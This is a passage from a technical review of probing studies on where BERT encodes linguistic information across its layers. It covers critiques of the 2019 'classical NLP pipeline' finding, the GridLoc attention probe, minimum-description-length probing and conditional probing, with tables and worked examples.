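| Centre of gravity | 0.319 | 0.44 |
| Expected layer | 0.933 | 0.0005 |
| K of the differential scores (high means concentrated) | −0.869 | 0.005 |
| Decline of the differential scores with depth | −0.793 | 0.02 |

The correlation for the expected layer is very strong (0.933), as the pipeline order predicts, but Niu and colleagues don't accept it as evidence about depth. They object to averaging layer numbers, which are ordinal, and they point out that the correlation with spread, in the third row, is nearly as strong. A more even spread can itself raise a task's expected layer, so the 0.933 could largely reflect spread.

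Spread also correlates with difficulty (r = −0.879, p = 0.004), although the paper doesn't explain how it measured difficulty. Tasks later in the pipeline order may therefore be both harder and more spread out, and eight tasks are far too few to tell whether order or difficulty explains the spread. They are also too few to conclude much from the weak correlation for the centre of gravity (r = 0.319). The usual 95% confidence interval for that correlation runs from about −0.50 to 0.84, so the data are consistent with anything from a moderate reversal to a strong order.

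The objection about ordinal numbers also applies to the critics' own test. Pearson's r treats the eight positions as evenly spaced, which nobody has shown them to be. For example, it treats the step from parts of speech to constituents as equal to the step from semantic roles to coreference.

The last row of the table comes from an analysis that avoids part of this problem. The differential scores were available only as bar charts without numbers, so Niu and colleagues ranked each task's bars from largest to smallest and used Kendall's tau to compare that ranking with the order of the layers. Tau is 1 if the gains shrink steadily from layer 1 to layer 24 and −1 if they grow steadily, so a task that BERT handles late should have a low value. Tau was 0.659 for parts of speech, 0.413 for constituents, 0.493 for dependencies, 0.377 for named entities, 0.333 for semantic roles, 0.428 for coreference,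 0.370 for proto-roles and 0.261 for relations.

All eight values are positive, so no task's gains come mostly in the later layers. Even for relations, the lower layer brings the larger gain in about 63% of layer pairs, compared with about 83% for parts of speech. This fits the differential scores, which peak at layer 1 for six of the eight tasks.

The values do tend to decrease along the pipeline order (r = −0.793). Niu and colleagues stress that this correlation is weaker than the one with spread, but a gap of 0.08 means little with eight tasks. Ranks also discard the size of each gain. A trivial difference between layers 22 and 23 counts as much as the difference between layers 1 and 2, even though many probes make their biggest jump at layer 1.

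### Stripes instead of stages

Niu and colleagues say that the published data fit their alternative, in which parallel stripes of information run through all the layers, as well as they fit a pipeline. That is right if the pipeline claim means that each task has its own region of the network. *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* makes such a claim in its abstract, which says that BERT represents the pipeline's steps "in an interpretable and localizable way", and stripes that run through all the layers are not localizable. But the stripes picture is compatible with an order in the tasks' average layers, and even predicts one, since semantic scores that build up more evenly also have higher expected layers. The order reported in 2019 would then be a real ranking of how gradually the scores improve.

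The objection has had little effect on how people describe BERT. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) still treats it as established that the lower layers hold surface features and word forms, the middle layers syntax and the upper layers meaning, and cites both 2019 studies. *Derivational Probing* still uses the expected layer as its summary statistic.

### The two tasks that the 2019 order left out

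The weak correlation for the centre of gravity has two problems. It is based on a small number of tasks, and it compares the 2019 data with an order that Tenney, Das and Pavlick did not propose. Niu and colleagues put proto-roles and relations in the last two places, but the sequence stated in the 2019 paper omits both.

To see how much this matters, we assume the eight centres of gravity below for BERT-large. The assumption looks safe because these values reproduce the r of 0.319 to three decimal places.

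| Task | Place in the eight-task order | Centre of gravity | In the stated 2019 sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 1 | 11.68 | yes |
| Constituent | 2 | 13.06 | yes |
| Dependency | 3 | 13.75 | yes |
| Named entity | 4 | 13.16 | only in the abstract |
| Semantic role | 5 | 13.63 | yes |
| Coreference | 6 | 15.80 | yes |
| Semantic proto-role | 7 | 12.72 | no |
| Relation | 8 | 12.83 | no |

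Numbering the five tasks in the stated sequence from 1 to 5 gives an r of 0.94 (p ≈ 0.02). With named entities placed where the abstract puts them, r is 0.87. Niu and colleagues did neither calculation. Proto-roles and relations account for nearly all of the weakness they found.

Those two centres are low because the mixing weights for both tasks are nearly uniform, and perfectly even weights would give a centre of 12. So 12.72 and 12.83 don't locate the two tasks at the same depth as syntax, or at any other depth.

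Niu and colleagues call the final three tasks "not localizable at all", and this evidence supports them on two of the three but not on coreference. Coreference has a centre of 15.80, which is further from 12 than any other task's, and evenly spread weights can't produce such a number. It may well use many layers, but its weights lean clearly towards the upper part of the model.

The 0.94 correlation also deserves some suspicion, because dropping tasks that don't fit is an easy way to raise a correlation. The 2019 paper claims both that five tasks follow a specific sequence and that semantics in general lies above syntax. Proto-roles and relations are irrelevant to the first claim, but they count against the second, because both are semantic tasks with lower centres than constituents.

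The 0.94 also depends heavily on the two ends of the sequence. Constituents, dependencies and semantic roles are within 0.7 of a layer of one another, and dependencies and semantic roles are in the wrong order by 0.12. The centres of gravity mainly show that parts of speech are low, coreference is high, and these three tasks are close together in between.

Leaving out the same three tasks also weakens the evidence from the rank-based values for the decline of the differential scores. Their correlation with the pipeline order is −0.79 across all eight tasks but −0.70 across the remaining five, with a p of about 0.19. The correlation weakens because the gains for coreference fall off with depth about as steadily as those for constituents.

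### How GridLoc works

The statistical tests could only reanalyze old results, while GridLoc produces new ones. Niu and colleagues designed it to address limits in the earlier probes. The 2019 mixing weights are the same for every sentence, so if tense were easiest to read at layer 3 in half the sentences and at layer 9 in the other half, they would hide the difference. The earlier probes also received fixed spans, or only the start-of-sentence marker in the work of Jawahar and colleagues, so they couldn't show which words carry the information.

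GridLoc receives the vectors of all tokens at all layers and narrows them down in stages:

1. At each layer, a small recurrent network reads the token vectors one after another and gives each token a score. Softmax turns the scores into weights, and the weighted sum of the token vectors becomes the vector for that layer.
2. The probe scores these layer vectors. Softmax again turns the scores into weights, and the weighted sum of the layer vectors becomes a single vector for the sentence.
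3. A small classifier predicts the label from that vector.

If Hₖ stands for all the token vectors at layer k, the steps before the classifier are

token weights at layer k = softmax(w · RNN(Hₖ))

vₖ = the sum of the token vectors at layer k, each times its weight

layer weights = softmax(u · v₁, …, u · v₁₂)

The parameters w and u stay fixed after training, but the scores also depend on the vectors that BERT produces, so the same probe can give two sentences quite different weights. Such learned weights over inputs are called attention, after the similar step inside BERT.

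Niu and colleagues ran GridLoc on the ten SentEval tasks with BERT-base and the training settings of the 2019 study. They trained each probe with 20 random seeds, which fix its starting values, and recorded 30 epochs, or passes through the training data, for 600 snapshots per task. For each snapshot, they took the layer with the most weight and compared it with the three groups of tasks, as before. Tau was 0.503 with the surface tasks and 0.134 without them.

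The result agrees with the one from the best layers. Surface tasks use the lower layers, and syntactic and semantic tasks share the middle and upper ones. Niu and colleagues consider the new test more robust because it has 600 data points per task. It reduces the influence of a lucky or unlucky training run, but there are still ten tasks, and more snapshots of the probes can't settle disputes over the tasks' labels, such as whether tense is semantic.

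Many of the snapshots also come from probes that hadn't finished training. In one run on the replaced-word task, the probe performed best at epoch 3, but its average layer weights didn't settle until about epoch 15 (Niu 2024, *Dissecting Language Models to Understand Their Internal Workings*). It is hard to say which epoch's weights better reflect BERT. Unsettled weights add noise, which tends to pull a correlation towards zero.

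### Unstable layers and stable words

The layer weights vary a lot between sentences. For the first three test sentences of the task on swapped neighbours, the same trained probe gave three very different distributions over the layers. To summarise this variation, Niu and colleagues found the layer with the most weight for each sentence and computed the standard deviation of these layers, which measures how far they typically lie from their average. The table shows this standard deviation beside the words that received most of the weight.

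| Task | Where the token weights fall | Standard deviation of the top layer |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence length | the marker at the start of the sentence | 1.47 |
| Word content | the word in question | 0.79 |
| Tree depth | different words at different layers | 0.58 |
| Top constituents | the first one or two words | 1.03 |
| Swapped neighbouring words | the two swapped words | 1.95 |
| Tense | the verb, or an ending such as "ed" | 2.36 |
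| Subject number | the subject noun or its ending | 1.19 |
| Object number | the object noun or its ending | 0.90 |
| Replaced word | the replaced noun or verb | 1.59 |
| Swapped clauses | the conjunction that joins them | 0.95 |

According to the paper's text, the figure is at least one layer for all but two tasks, but the table shows four tasks below 1. The point still holds. In the results of Jawahar and colleagues, the average best layer is 7.3 for syntactic tasks and 8.6 for semantic ones, and that gap of 1.3 layers is about the size of the typical variation between sentences within a single task.

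The results also depend on the probe's random seed. With one seed, the layer given the most weight in the swapped-neighbours task varied across sentences with a standard deviation of 2.16, and for one group of sentences it was layer 12. With another seed, the standard deviation was 0.78 and the group at layer 12 disappeared. BERT and the sentences were the same in both runs, so the location found for a task in a single run depends partly on the seed.

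The probe's choice of token is far more stable. For nearly every sentence, it puts its weight on the same token at every layer, and that token makes linguistic sense, such as the verb when the task is to identify tense. When the task is to detect swapped words and the sentence has none, the weights go to places where a swap would be easy to notice, such as prepositions, determiners and punctuation.

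These token positions matter for interpreting the 2019 scores, though this isn't explicit in the paper. Jawahar and colleagues read everything from the starting marker, whose vector can reveal the tense only after attention has carried that information over from the verb. The best layer for a task in their table therefore partly reflects when information reaches the marker. This is clearest for word content, where their probe recognises which word a sentence contains only 24.9% of the time at layer 1 and 69.8% at layer 4, even though the words are already in BERT's input. GridLoc instead takes the answer from the word itself.

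Sentence length may be another case. *Delving into BERT Representations to Explain Sentence Probing Results* found that closing tokens, such as the full stop and the end marker, still show distinct patterns in BERT's final layers depending on their position in the sentence. Since the last token's position is nearly the same as the sentence's length, the length may still be readable near the top of BERT, though not from the marker at the start. GridLoc could use the closing tokens but relied on the starting marker and the lower layers, which is some evidence that the information is easier to use there.

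### The exception of tree depth

Tree depth is the only task where the probe selects different words at different layers. For this task, Niu and colleagues automatically tagged each word's part of speech and computed the average layer at which the probe gives most weight to each part of speech. The averages for the five most common were 3.19 for prepositions, 5.03 for verbs, 6.68 for pronouns, 7.18 for punctuation and 7.33 for nouns.

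They tested the differences with point-biserial correlations, which relate a yes-or-no property, such as whether a word is a preposition or a noun, to a number, here the layer. The strongest correlation, for prepositions versus punctuation, was 0.483, and the next four ranged from 0.399 to 0.462. The p-values were all tiny, as expected with tens of thousands of words, so the size of the correlations is the better guide. The 0.483 correlation means the distinction accounts for about 23% of the variation in layers. All five of the strongest pairs include prepositions, so the result is mainly evidence that prepositions sit at low layers, and much weaker evidence that every part of speech has its own level.

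Niu and colleagues draw two conclusions from this pattern. First, if the probe distinguishes parts of speech, it must be getting that information from BERT, because the labels for tree depth don't contain it. This counters the common worry that probes merely learn the task from their training labels. Second, they argue that the pattern conflicts with the pipeline picture, because information from one level of the pipeline, parts of speech, turns up in different layers.

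Neither conclusion is well supported. English has few prepositions, and the ones that stand out in the paper's example are "to", "of", "on" and "at". A probe can learn to detect these particular words without representing prepositions as a category, just as it could learn to detect commas. If a probe for tree depth uses prepositions at layer 3, that shows they help to estimate tree depth there, not that their part of speech is easiest to read at that layer. The same pattern could appear in a model whose part-of-speech tags were all perfectly readable at layer 1. Niu and colleagues admit that they don't know how the pattern relates to tree depth and call the evidence preliminary. BERT also does poorly on this task, with a best score of 41.3% in the 2019 study.

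### Attention weights as evidence

GridLoc's results depend on the assumption that a layer with a large weight matters to the task. Niu and colleagues defend this assumption by arguing that attention has generally proved a good indicator of which features are important, though they concede that this is controversial. They also say that attention weights don't overfit, because training doesn't optimise them directly. That seems too optimistic. Training does optimise the parameters that produce the weights, so the weights can still pick up chance patterns in the training sentences. The differences between seeds suggest that the weights depend rather weakly on BERT.

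Those differences may arise because BERT's skip connections make several layers about equally useful to a probe, so small chance differences in training determine which one gets the weight. If so, the instability is evidence that the same information is available in many layers, which counts against distinct peaks and in favour of stripes. A more direct test would remove a layer from the probe's input and measure how far the probe's accuracy falls, since a layer can have a large weight and still be easy to replace.

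The weights are weaker evidence of the order in which information first appears, because nothing pushes GridLoc, or the 2019 probe with access to all layers, to favour the earliest layer with enough information for the task. GridLoc's weights for syntax and semantics could look the same even if syntax appeared first in every sentence.

GridLoc also covers only the ten SentEval tasks, so it doesn't test semantic roles or coreference. Niu and colleagues rely on correlations over eight tasks to assess the sequence that Tenney, Das and Pavlick proposed, and the weakest of those correlations depends on the two tasks that the sequence left out.

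## Scoring each layer on its own by description length

Training a separate probe on each layer leaves no mixing weights to interpret. Jawahar and colleagues had already probed BERT this way, scoring the probes by accuracy. In 2021, Fayyaz and colleagues scored separate probes on each layer of BERT-base by description length, which counts both a probe's errors and the effort of training it.

### Why accuracy separates layers poorly

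Voita and Titov (2020) introduced the method in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* and tested it on ELMo, a model with two layers above layer 0. They trained part-of-speech probes with five random seeds. With one seed, the probe labelled 97.48% of words correctly from layer 1 and 97.31% from layer 2. With another, the figures were 97.38% and 97.48%, so the better layer changed with the seed. The probes trained on 950,000 labelled words, enough for a probe to learn to predict the tags from either layer.

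A large probe can even learn labels that have nothing to do with language. John Hewitt and Percy Liang showed this in 2019 with control tasks, in which each word in the vocabulary gets a random tag that stays the same in every sentence. The vectors contain no pattern that would predict these tags, so the probe has to memorise them word by word. The table gives the description lengths for ELMo's layers on real and random tags, in thousands of bits (shorter is better).

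| Layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Description length, real tags | Description length, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7 | 96.3 | 173 | 302 |
| 1 | 97.5 | 91.9 | 96 | 515 |
| 2 | 97.3 | 89.4 | 115 | 717 |

At layer 0, the probe is more accurate on the random tags than on the real ones, because a word's random tag never changes with context and its real tag sometimes does. High accuracy therefore does not prove that the vectors are organised by part of speech. The description length of the random tags is nearly twice that of the real ones, because memorising them takes far more training data. Layers 1 and 2 differ by 0.2 points in accuracy but by 20% in description length.

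Hewitt and Liang's remedy was to adjust the probe, mainly by making it smaller, until it did well on real tags and badly on random ones. Voita (2020) objects in a blog post that nobody knows whether a probe tuned on one task is still reasonable for another. The tuning also did little to separate the layers, which still scored 97.3 and 97.0. Description length needs less tuning. Across ten probe sizes, the real tags took 87,000 to 96,000 bits with layer 1 of ELMo and 107,000 to 116,000 with layer 2.

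### How online coding works

Suppose Alice and Bob both have BERT's vectors for a set of words, but only Alice has the labels, and she wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. If they share a trained probe, she can use its predictions to shorten the message. If the probe gives a label probability p, sending that label takes −log₂ p bits. The correct label takes 0.15 bits if the probe gives it a probability of 90%, one bit at 50%, and 6.6 bits at 1%, so confident mistakes lengthen the message most.

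If the probe itself were free, Alice could use an enormous one that had memorised every label, and the message would cost nothing. The description length therefore has to include the cost of the probe. One way is to send the probe's parameters as well, each only as precisely as necessary, which Voita and Titov call variational coding. Fayyaz and colleagues chose the other way, online coding, because it is easier to implement. Here Alice never sends the probe, and Bob trains an identical one from the labels he has already received:

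1. Alice and Bob agree on the design of the probe, its random starting values and the training procedure.
2. Alice sends the first 0.1% of the labels without any compression. With K possible labels, each costs log₂ K bits.
3. Both train the probe on these labels and end up with the same probe.
4. Alice uses it to encode the next portion, up to 0.2% of the labels.
5. Both train a new probe on everything sent so far, and Alice uses that one for the next portion. The total roughly doubles each time, until Bob has all the labels.

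No real message is involved. The researcher trains a probe on larger and larger parts of the data and adds up what the labels would have cost:

description length = t₁ × log₂ K + the sum of −log₂ p over all later labels

Here t₁ is the number of labels in the first portion, and p is the probability that the most recent probe gives to the correct label.

Suppose Alice sends 800 labels in four portions. There are four kinds of label, so each takes two bits uncompressed. The figures below for bits per label are invented.

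| Portion | Labels the probe has learned from | Bits per label, layer A | Total, layer A | Bits per label, layer B | Total, layer B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 100 | 0 | 2 | 200 | 2 | 200 |
| Next 100 | 100 | 0.8 | 80 | 1.6 | 160 |
| Next 200 | 200 | 0.5 | 100 | 1.1 | 220 |
| Last 400 | 400 | 0.3 | 120 | 0.55 | 220 |
| All 800 | | | 500 | | 800 |

Now suppose a probe trained on all 800 labels does equally well with either layer, needing 0.25 bits per label, or 200 bits in total. The two layers would then have the same accuracy. The other 300 bits for layer A and 600 for layer B come from learning the task, and the difference shows that the labels are easier to extract from layer A. Voita and Titov split the online code into the same two parts.

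A larger dataset has a longer description, so Fayyaz and colleagues report compression instead:

compression = N × log₂ K / description length

N is the number of labels, and the numerator is the number of bits needed to send them uncompressed, which is equivalent to guessing each label at random. Random guessing therefore has a compression of 1. In the example, the numerator is 1,600 bits, so the compression is 3.2 for layer A and 2.0 for layer B.

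Compression lets us compare a model's layers on one task, but not one task with another. In BERT-base, the best layer for each task compresses dependency labels 15.25 times and coreference labels only 4.58 times, even though a coreference label then takes fewer bits (0.22, against 0.37 for a dependency label). Coreference compresses less because it has only two labels, "same referent" and "different referent". Guessing uniformly between them takes one bit per label, while guessing among the 49 dependency labels takes 5.6. Some compression can also come from label frequencies alone. If four pairs in five had different referents, a code that used this fact and ignored the vectors would already compress the labels 1.39 times.

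### The best layers in BERT-base

Fayyaz and colleagues kept BERT-base frozen and probed each of its 13 layers, counting layer 0, on five of the eight edge-probing tasks. Each probe reduced each vector to 256 numbers, combined the vectors within a span using learned weights, and predicted the label. The table shows the compression scores.

| Task | Possible labels | Training examples | Layer 0 | Best layer | Layer 12 | Layers within 5% of the best |
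|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic role | 66 | 598,983 | 7.93 | 13.94 (layer 7) | 11.46 | 5 to 9 |
| Dependency | 49 | 203,919 | 5.99 | 15.25 (layer 8) | 11.06 | 7 and 8 |
| Named entity | 18 | 128,738 | 8.37 | 16.87 (layer 9) | 15.64 | 7 to 11 |
| Coreference | 2 | 207,830 | 2.74 | 4.58 (layer 9) | 4.09 | 8 to 10 |
| Relation | 19 | 6,851 | 1.51 | 3.04 (layer 9) | 2.57 | 8 to 10 |

The best layers for the five tasks all lie within three layers of one another. Their order also differs slightly from the pipeline's, since semantic roles peak one layer below dependencies. Coreference still peaks last, together with entities and relations.

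Even these small differences are doubtful, because the curves are nearly flat at the top. Semantic roles score 13.73, 13.94 and 13.88 in layers 6 to 8, and entities score 16.77, 16.87 and 16.59 in layers 8 to 10. Layer 8 comes within 4% of the best score on every task. Someone who had to choose a single layer of BERT-base for all five tasks would lose very little by taking layer 8, which is hard to reconcile with the idea of distinct peaks. (Whether layer 8 of 12 counts as "middle" or "upper" is another matter. Graichen and colleagues found that studies draw this line in different places.)

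Fayyaz and colleagues give one score per layer, with no error bars, but we can roughly gauge the noise from their other results. They repeated all the measurements after fine-tuning BERT, which means training it further, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Fine-tuning changed mainly the top layers, so the layer-0 scores should have stayed almost the same. They moved by up to 1.1%, for example from 8.37 to 8.28 for entities. Part of that may be a real change, but the gap between layers 7 and 8 for semantic roles is only 0.4%, and the gap between layers 8 and 9 for entities is 0.6%, so we can't identify the best layer for either task to within one layer. In the fine-tuned model, dependencies and semantic roles both peak at layer 7, and entities and coreference both peak at layer 8.

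On every task, compression falls again towards the top of the model. Fayyaz and colleagues suspect that this comes from BERT's training. The final layers have to recover the original words, and bringing the vectors closer to plain words may remove some of the information about context. Compression falls most for dependencies, which score only slightly better at layer 12 than at layer 3. In the other models in the study, linguistic information is concentrated in different layers, lower than BERT's in XLNet and higher in ELECTRA.

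### Centres of gravity with and without layer 0

Picking the best layer for a task uses only one of its thirteen scores. To use them all, Fayyaz and colleagues computed a centre of gravity for each task, weighting the layers by their compression scores instead of by mixing weights. Since the compression scores don't sum to one, they divided the weighted sum by the sum of the scores.

The paper shows the results only as a chart. The values below are recalculated from its layer scores, and the last two columns contain measures the paper doesn't include.

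| Task | Compression | Compression minus the layer-0 score | Bits saved compared with layer 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic role | 6.32 | 6.96 | 6.87 |
| Dependency | 6.52 | 7.03 | 6.85 |
| Named entity | 6.55 | 7.30 | 7.01 |
| Relation | 6.62 | 7.63 | 7.31 |
| Coreference | 6.53 | 7.91 | 7.64 |
| Perfectly even scores | 6.00 | 6.50 | 6.50 |

The pipeline order has almost disappeared in the first column. Semantic roles come first, and dependencies, entities and coreference are within 0.03 of a layer of one another.

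This column is flawed, however, because the average counts the compression a probe achieves at layer 0 again at every later layer. That compression comes from the words in the spans and the frequencies of the labels, not from BERT's processing. For coreference it is 2.74, out of a maximum of 4.58. Over 13 layers it adds up to 35.6 out of a total of 49.5, so 72% of the weight is spread evenly across the layers. This even part has a centre of exactly 6, and it pulls the whole average towards the middle of the model. For dependencies the even part is only 50%.

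The second column removes this part by subtracting the layer-0 score from every layer. All the centres rise, partly because layer 0 now has no weight. But coreference rises much more than the rest and ends up last, 0.9 of a layer above dependencies. This result doesn't depend on mixing weights, and it matches the 2019 claim that coreference comes late.

Semantic roles and dependencies have practically the same centre, so semantic roles don't move above dependencies. The individual layers give no sign that dependencies come first either. At every layer up to 7, the probes for semantic roles have made a slightly larger share of their eventual gain over layer 0 than the probes for dependencies. In BERT-base, the two kinds of label become easier to extract together, which fits their nearly equal centres of gravity in BERT-large.

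Subtracting compression scores is somewhat arbitrary, since compression is a ratio. The last column therefore weights each layer by the number of bits it saves compared with layer 0. Coreference is still last, and semantic roles and dependencies are still nearly level, although their order has reversed, with a gap of 0.02. The fine-tuned model gives similar results after subtraction, with 6.8 for semantic roles, 6.9 for dependencies and 7.6 for coreference.

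A task's centre can still be late either because its score rises late or because its score stays high in the upper layers. The coreference score does rise late. By layer 4, its probes have made less than half of their eventual gain, compared with about three quarters for dependencies and semantic roles. Entity probes, by contrast, have made 35% of their gain by layer 1, more than those for any other task. Their centre is higher than that of semantic roles because their score barely falls in the upper layers.

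These five tasks test only part of the 2019 order. They don't include parts of speech or constituents, so they can't test the claim that BERT starts with word classes and phrases. They cover only dependencies, semantic roles and coreference from the stated sequence. The results do not show dependencies coming before semantic roles, but they do show semantic roles coming before coreference. Fayyaz and colleagues used only the smaller BERT because they lacked computing resources, and a model with 24 layers might separate the tasks more clearly.

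### How far description length depends on the data and the code

Voita and Titov show that description length is more stable than accuracy when the probe or the seed changes, but it is sensitive to the amount of data. In *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors* (2020), Whitney, Song and colleagues ranked ELMo's layers for part-of-speech tagging with datasets of different sizes. With 461 examples, layer 0 had the shortest description, 12% shorter than layer 1's. With 474,838 examples, layer 1 had the shortest, 43% shorter than layer 0's. A likely reason is that a common word has the same vector at layer 0 every time it appears, so a probe can learn its usual tag from very few examples, while the higher layers help only once the probe has learned to use context.

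Whitney and colleagues propose setting a target level of performance and measuring how much data, or how many extra bits, a probe needs to reach it. If the probe misses the target even with all the available data, the result is only a lower bound on what it needs, and the researcher knows it is too early to rank the layers.

Fayyaz and colleagues gave every layer the same data within a task, so their comparison of layers is fair for that amount of data. But the amount varies between tasks, with 87 times as many examples of semantic roles as of relations. If they used the same portions as Voita and Titov, the first probe for relations learned 19 labels from about seven examples, and the last from about 3,400. The score for relations therefore depends heavily on how well the probes learn from little data, and the best layer for relations might be different with more examples.

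Variational and online coding agree on large differences between layers, but not always on which of two similar layers is better. For entities in ELMo, variational coding gives a compression of 19.3 for layer 1 and 17.7 for layer 2, while online coding gives 19.8 and 19.9. The two codes also disagree about relations. Fayyaz and colleagues relied on Voita and Titov's finding that the codes agree, and their five tasks include both of these. Many of the gaps between neighbouring layers near BERT's peaks are as small as these.

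Nobody seems to have repeated the layer-by-layer measurements on several copies of BERT. The closest study is *Subspace Chronicles* (Müller-Eberstein, van der Goot and colleagues, 2023), which used five versions of BERT-base that differed in their random starting weights. Its probes used variational coding but received a learned mixture of all layers, so the centres of gravity come from the mixing weights. These centres varied little between versions, even though the directions in which the vectors encoded a task were almost unrelated. The depth of a task seems to be a stable property of BERT-base, at least by this measure.

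The same study also followed the five models through training. For a long time, the tasks shared much the same layers. Their depths settled only after about 500,000 training steps, well after most probes had neared their final scores. By then, identifying a text's topic had moved to lower layers, sentiment and inference between sentences had moved to higher ones, and the syntactic tasks and simpler semantic tasks had converged in the middle.

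## Where information is gained and where it is most available

Description length shows at which layer of BERT a label is easiest to extract, but not at which layer it became extractable, which can be much earlier. Suppose a part-of-speech probe is right 70% of the time at layer 0 and 90% at layer 1, then rises slowly to 93% at layer 7. The tags are most available at layer 7, but 20 of the 23 percentage points of improvement came at layer 1.

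In a hand-built pipeline, a component's place depends only on where it adds information. A tagger adds tags, which the parser and all later programs pass along. The tags are still fully available at the end of the pipeline, although the tagging happened earlier. Kunz and Kuhlmann (2022), in *Where Does Linguistic Information Emerge in Neural Language Models?*, use this comparison to question whether the layer with the best score is the right place to look, and they propose measures of the information gained at each layer.

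A simpler option is to find the layer where a probe first comes close to its best score. *Large Language Models as Neurolinguistic Subjects* (2024), which covers larger models, reports a "saturation layer", where F1 first reaches 95% of its peak, along with the peak layer. Applying this rule to Fayyaz and colleagues' compression scores for BERT-base puts semantic roles at layer 5, dependencies and entities at layer 7, and coreference and relations at layer 8. Every task moves down by a layer or two, and semantic roles still come before dependencies. But the rule works badly for tasks whose scores start high. In BERT-large, a part-of-speech probe on layer 0 already reaches 91% of the score it gets from all layers, so it will saturate almost at once, even if it needs many more layers to label the harder words correctly.

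### Giving the probe layer 0 as well

Researchers often measure what context adds by subtracting a layer-0 probe's score from that of a probe on a higher layer. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, point out that this comparison penalises the higher layer for any information it has lost since layer 0.

The identity of the word itself becomes harder to recover in BERT's higher layers. Kunz and Kuhlmann (2020), in *Classifier Probes May Just Learn from Linear Context Features*, trained probes to name the word that a vector stands for. Accuracy was highest at layer 0, at about 85%, and fell steadily until layer 11. A part-of-speech probe relies heavily on the word's identity, so its score may fall in the upper layers even if everything that BERT has added from context is still there.

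Hewitt, in *Conditional Probing and Usable Information*, illustrates the problem with a sentence that uses "record" as both a noun and a verb. A probe on context-free word vectors has to give both uses the same tag, and it labels 75% of the words in the sentence correctly. A hypothetical second representation encodes the part of speech only for words used in an uncommon way and is blank for all others, so a probe on it alone is right 25% of the time. This representation contains exactly the tags that the word vectors could not supply, but subtracting the word vectors' accuracy from its accuracy gives −50 points. A probe that receives the word vectors and this representation together gets every word right, 25 points more than the probe on word vectors alone.

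Conditional probing turns this into a general method. The researcher trains one probe on layer 0 and another on layer 0 concatenated with the layer being tested, then subtracts the first score from the second. The difference measures what the tested layer adds to layer 0, without penalizing it for lacking information that layer 0 already has.

Hewitt and colleagues base the method on a 2020 theory of usable information by Yilun Xu and colleagues. The usable information that layer k adds to layer 0 is

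H(label | layer 0) − H(label | layer 0 and layer k)

Here H is the lowest average cost per label, measured as −log₂ p, that any probe of a permitted kind can reach with that input. If every conceivable probe were permitted, this would be ordinary mutual information, which is no use for comparing layers. Permitting only linear probes, for example, gives "ease of extraction" an exact meaning. (Unlike description length, the measure ignores how many examples a probe needs in order to learn.)

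Hewitt and colleagues tested ELMo and RoBERTa-base, which has the same 12-layer design as BERT-base but a different training procedure. When layer 0's score is simply subtracted from each later layer's, layer 1 of ELMo adds 0.20 bits about a word's part of speech and layer 2 adds 0.16. With conditional probing, which makes layer 0 available to both probes, the figures are 0.22 and 0.20, so about half of the original difference came from layer 2 retaining less information about the word itself. For dependency labels, the gap between the two layers shrinks from 0.18 bits to 0.13. In RoBERTa, part-of-speech information seems to decay in the later layers when each layer is probed alone. Conditional probing shows that only the information already present in layer 0 decays, while the information that comes from context remains available until much later layers. For named entities and sentiment,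 conditioning on layer 0 changed nothing.

Kunz and Kuhlmann applied the method to BERT itself in 2022. They separated usual tags, where a word has its most frequent part of speech, from unusual ones, such as "record" as a verb. In English BERT-base, usual tags are most available at layer 4 when the probe sees one layer at a time, and at layer 10 when it also sees layer 0. For unusual tags, the best layer only moves from 7 to 8. This makes sense if scores drop in the upper layers because those layers retain less information about which word it is. A probe can predict a usual tag mostly from the word alone, but for an unusual tag the word doesn't help and can even mislead.

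Conditioning on layer 0 has also reversed the order in which tags peak. When layers are probed one at a time, unusual tags peak three layers above usual ones, as expected if they need more processing. When layer 0 is included, they peak two layers below. Kunz and Kuhlmann had expected the unusual tags to account for the deeper peak, but in English the curve for unusual tags falls more steeply towards the top layers than the curve for usual tags.

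Any study that scores each layer on its own can have this problem, including those of Jawahar and colleagues and of Fayyaz and colleagues. Some of the decline they found near the top of BERT may reflect a loss of information about the words themselves rather than a loss of linguistic analysis. The cumulative probes of 2019 are less affected because their mixture always included layer 0.

### Four measures of what a layer contributes

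Conditional probing still compares every layer with layer 0, so it measures availability. Kunz and Kuhlmann call comparisons with layer 0 global. To measure gain, they use local comparisons, which compare each layer with the one just below it. Either kind can be baselined (plain subtraction) or conditional (the probe receives both layers as input).

Write A(k) for the accuracy of a probe on layer k, and A(j, k) for the accuracy of a probe that receives layers j and k side by side. The four measures for layer k are

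global baselined = A(k) − A(0)

global conditional = A(0, k) − A(0)

local baselined = A(k) − A(k−1)

local conditional = A(k−1, k) − A(k−1)

Some tasks leave much more room for improvement than others, so Kunz and Kuhlmann also turn the local conditional gains into shares. Let Gₖ be the local conditional gain at layer k, or zero if that gain is negative. Then

share of emergent information at layer k = Gₖ / (G₁ + G₂ + … + G₁₂)

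The shares sum to one, and they can be compared between tasks. A variant uses the local baselined gains instead.

Here is an invented model with four layers. A probe on layer 0 has an accuracy of 70%.

| Layer k | A(k) | A(0, k) | A(k−1, k) | Global baselined | Global conditional | Local baselined | Local conditional | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81 | 82 | 82 | 11 | 12 | 11 | 12 | 60% |
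| 2 | 85 | 87 | 86 | 15 | 17 | 4 | 5 | 25% |
| 3 | 86 | 88 | 87 | 16 | 18 | 1 | 2 | 10% |
| 4 | 83 | 89 | 87 | 13 | 19 | −3 | 1 | 5% |

Information for the task is most available at layer 3, or at layer 4 if the probe can also use layer 0. Both local measures place the task at layer 1. All these answers are correct for the same model, but reporting only one could place the task at the bottom, near the top or at the top.

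The two local measures differ at layer 4. A probe on layer 4 is 3 points less accurate than a probe on layer 3, but a probe on both layers is 1 point more accurate than the probe on layer 3 alone. Layer 4 has therefore added information that raises accuracy by 1 point and lost information that lowers it by 4. The local baselined measure gives the net change, a drop of 3 points, and the local conditional measure gives the 1-point gain without subtracting the loss.

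The differential scores of 2019 already measured gain, and they too were highest in the early layers. Kunz and Kuhlmann overlook this when they write that previous work looked only at the point of highest overall information. Their measures do differ from the earlier one, because their probes take two neighbouring layers as input instead of a mixture of all layers up to the current one.

### What English BERT gains at layer 1

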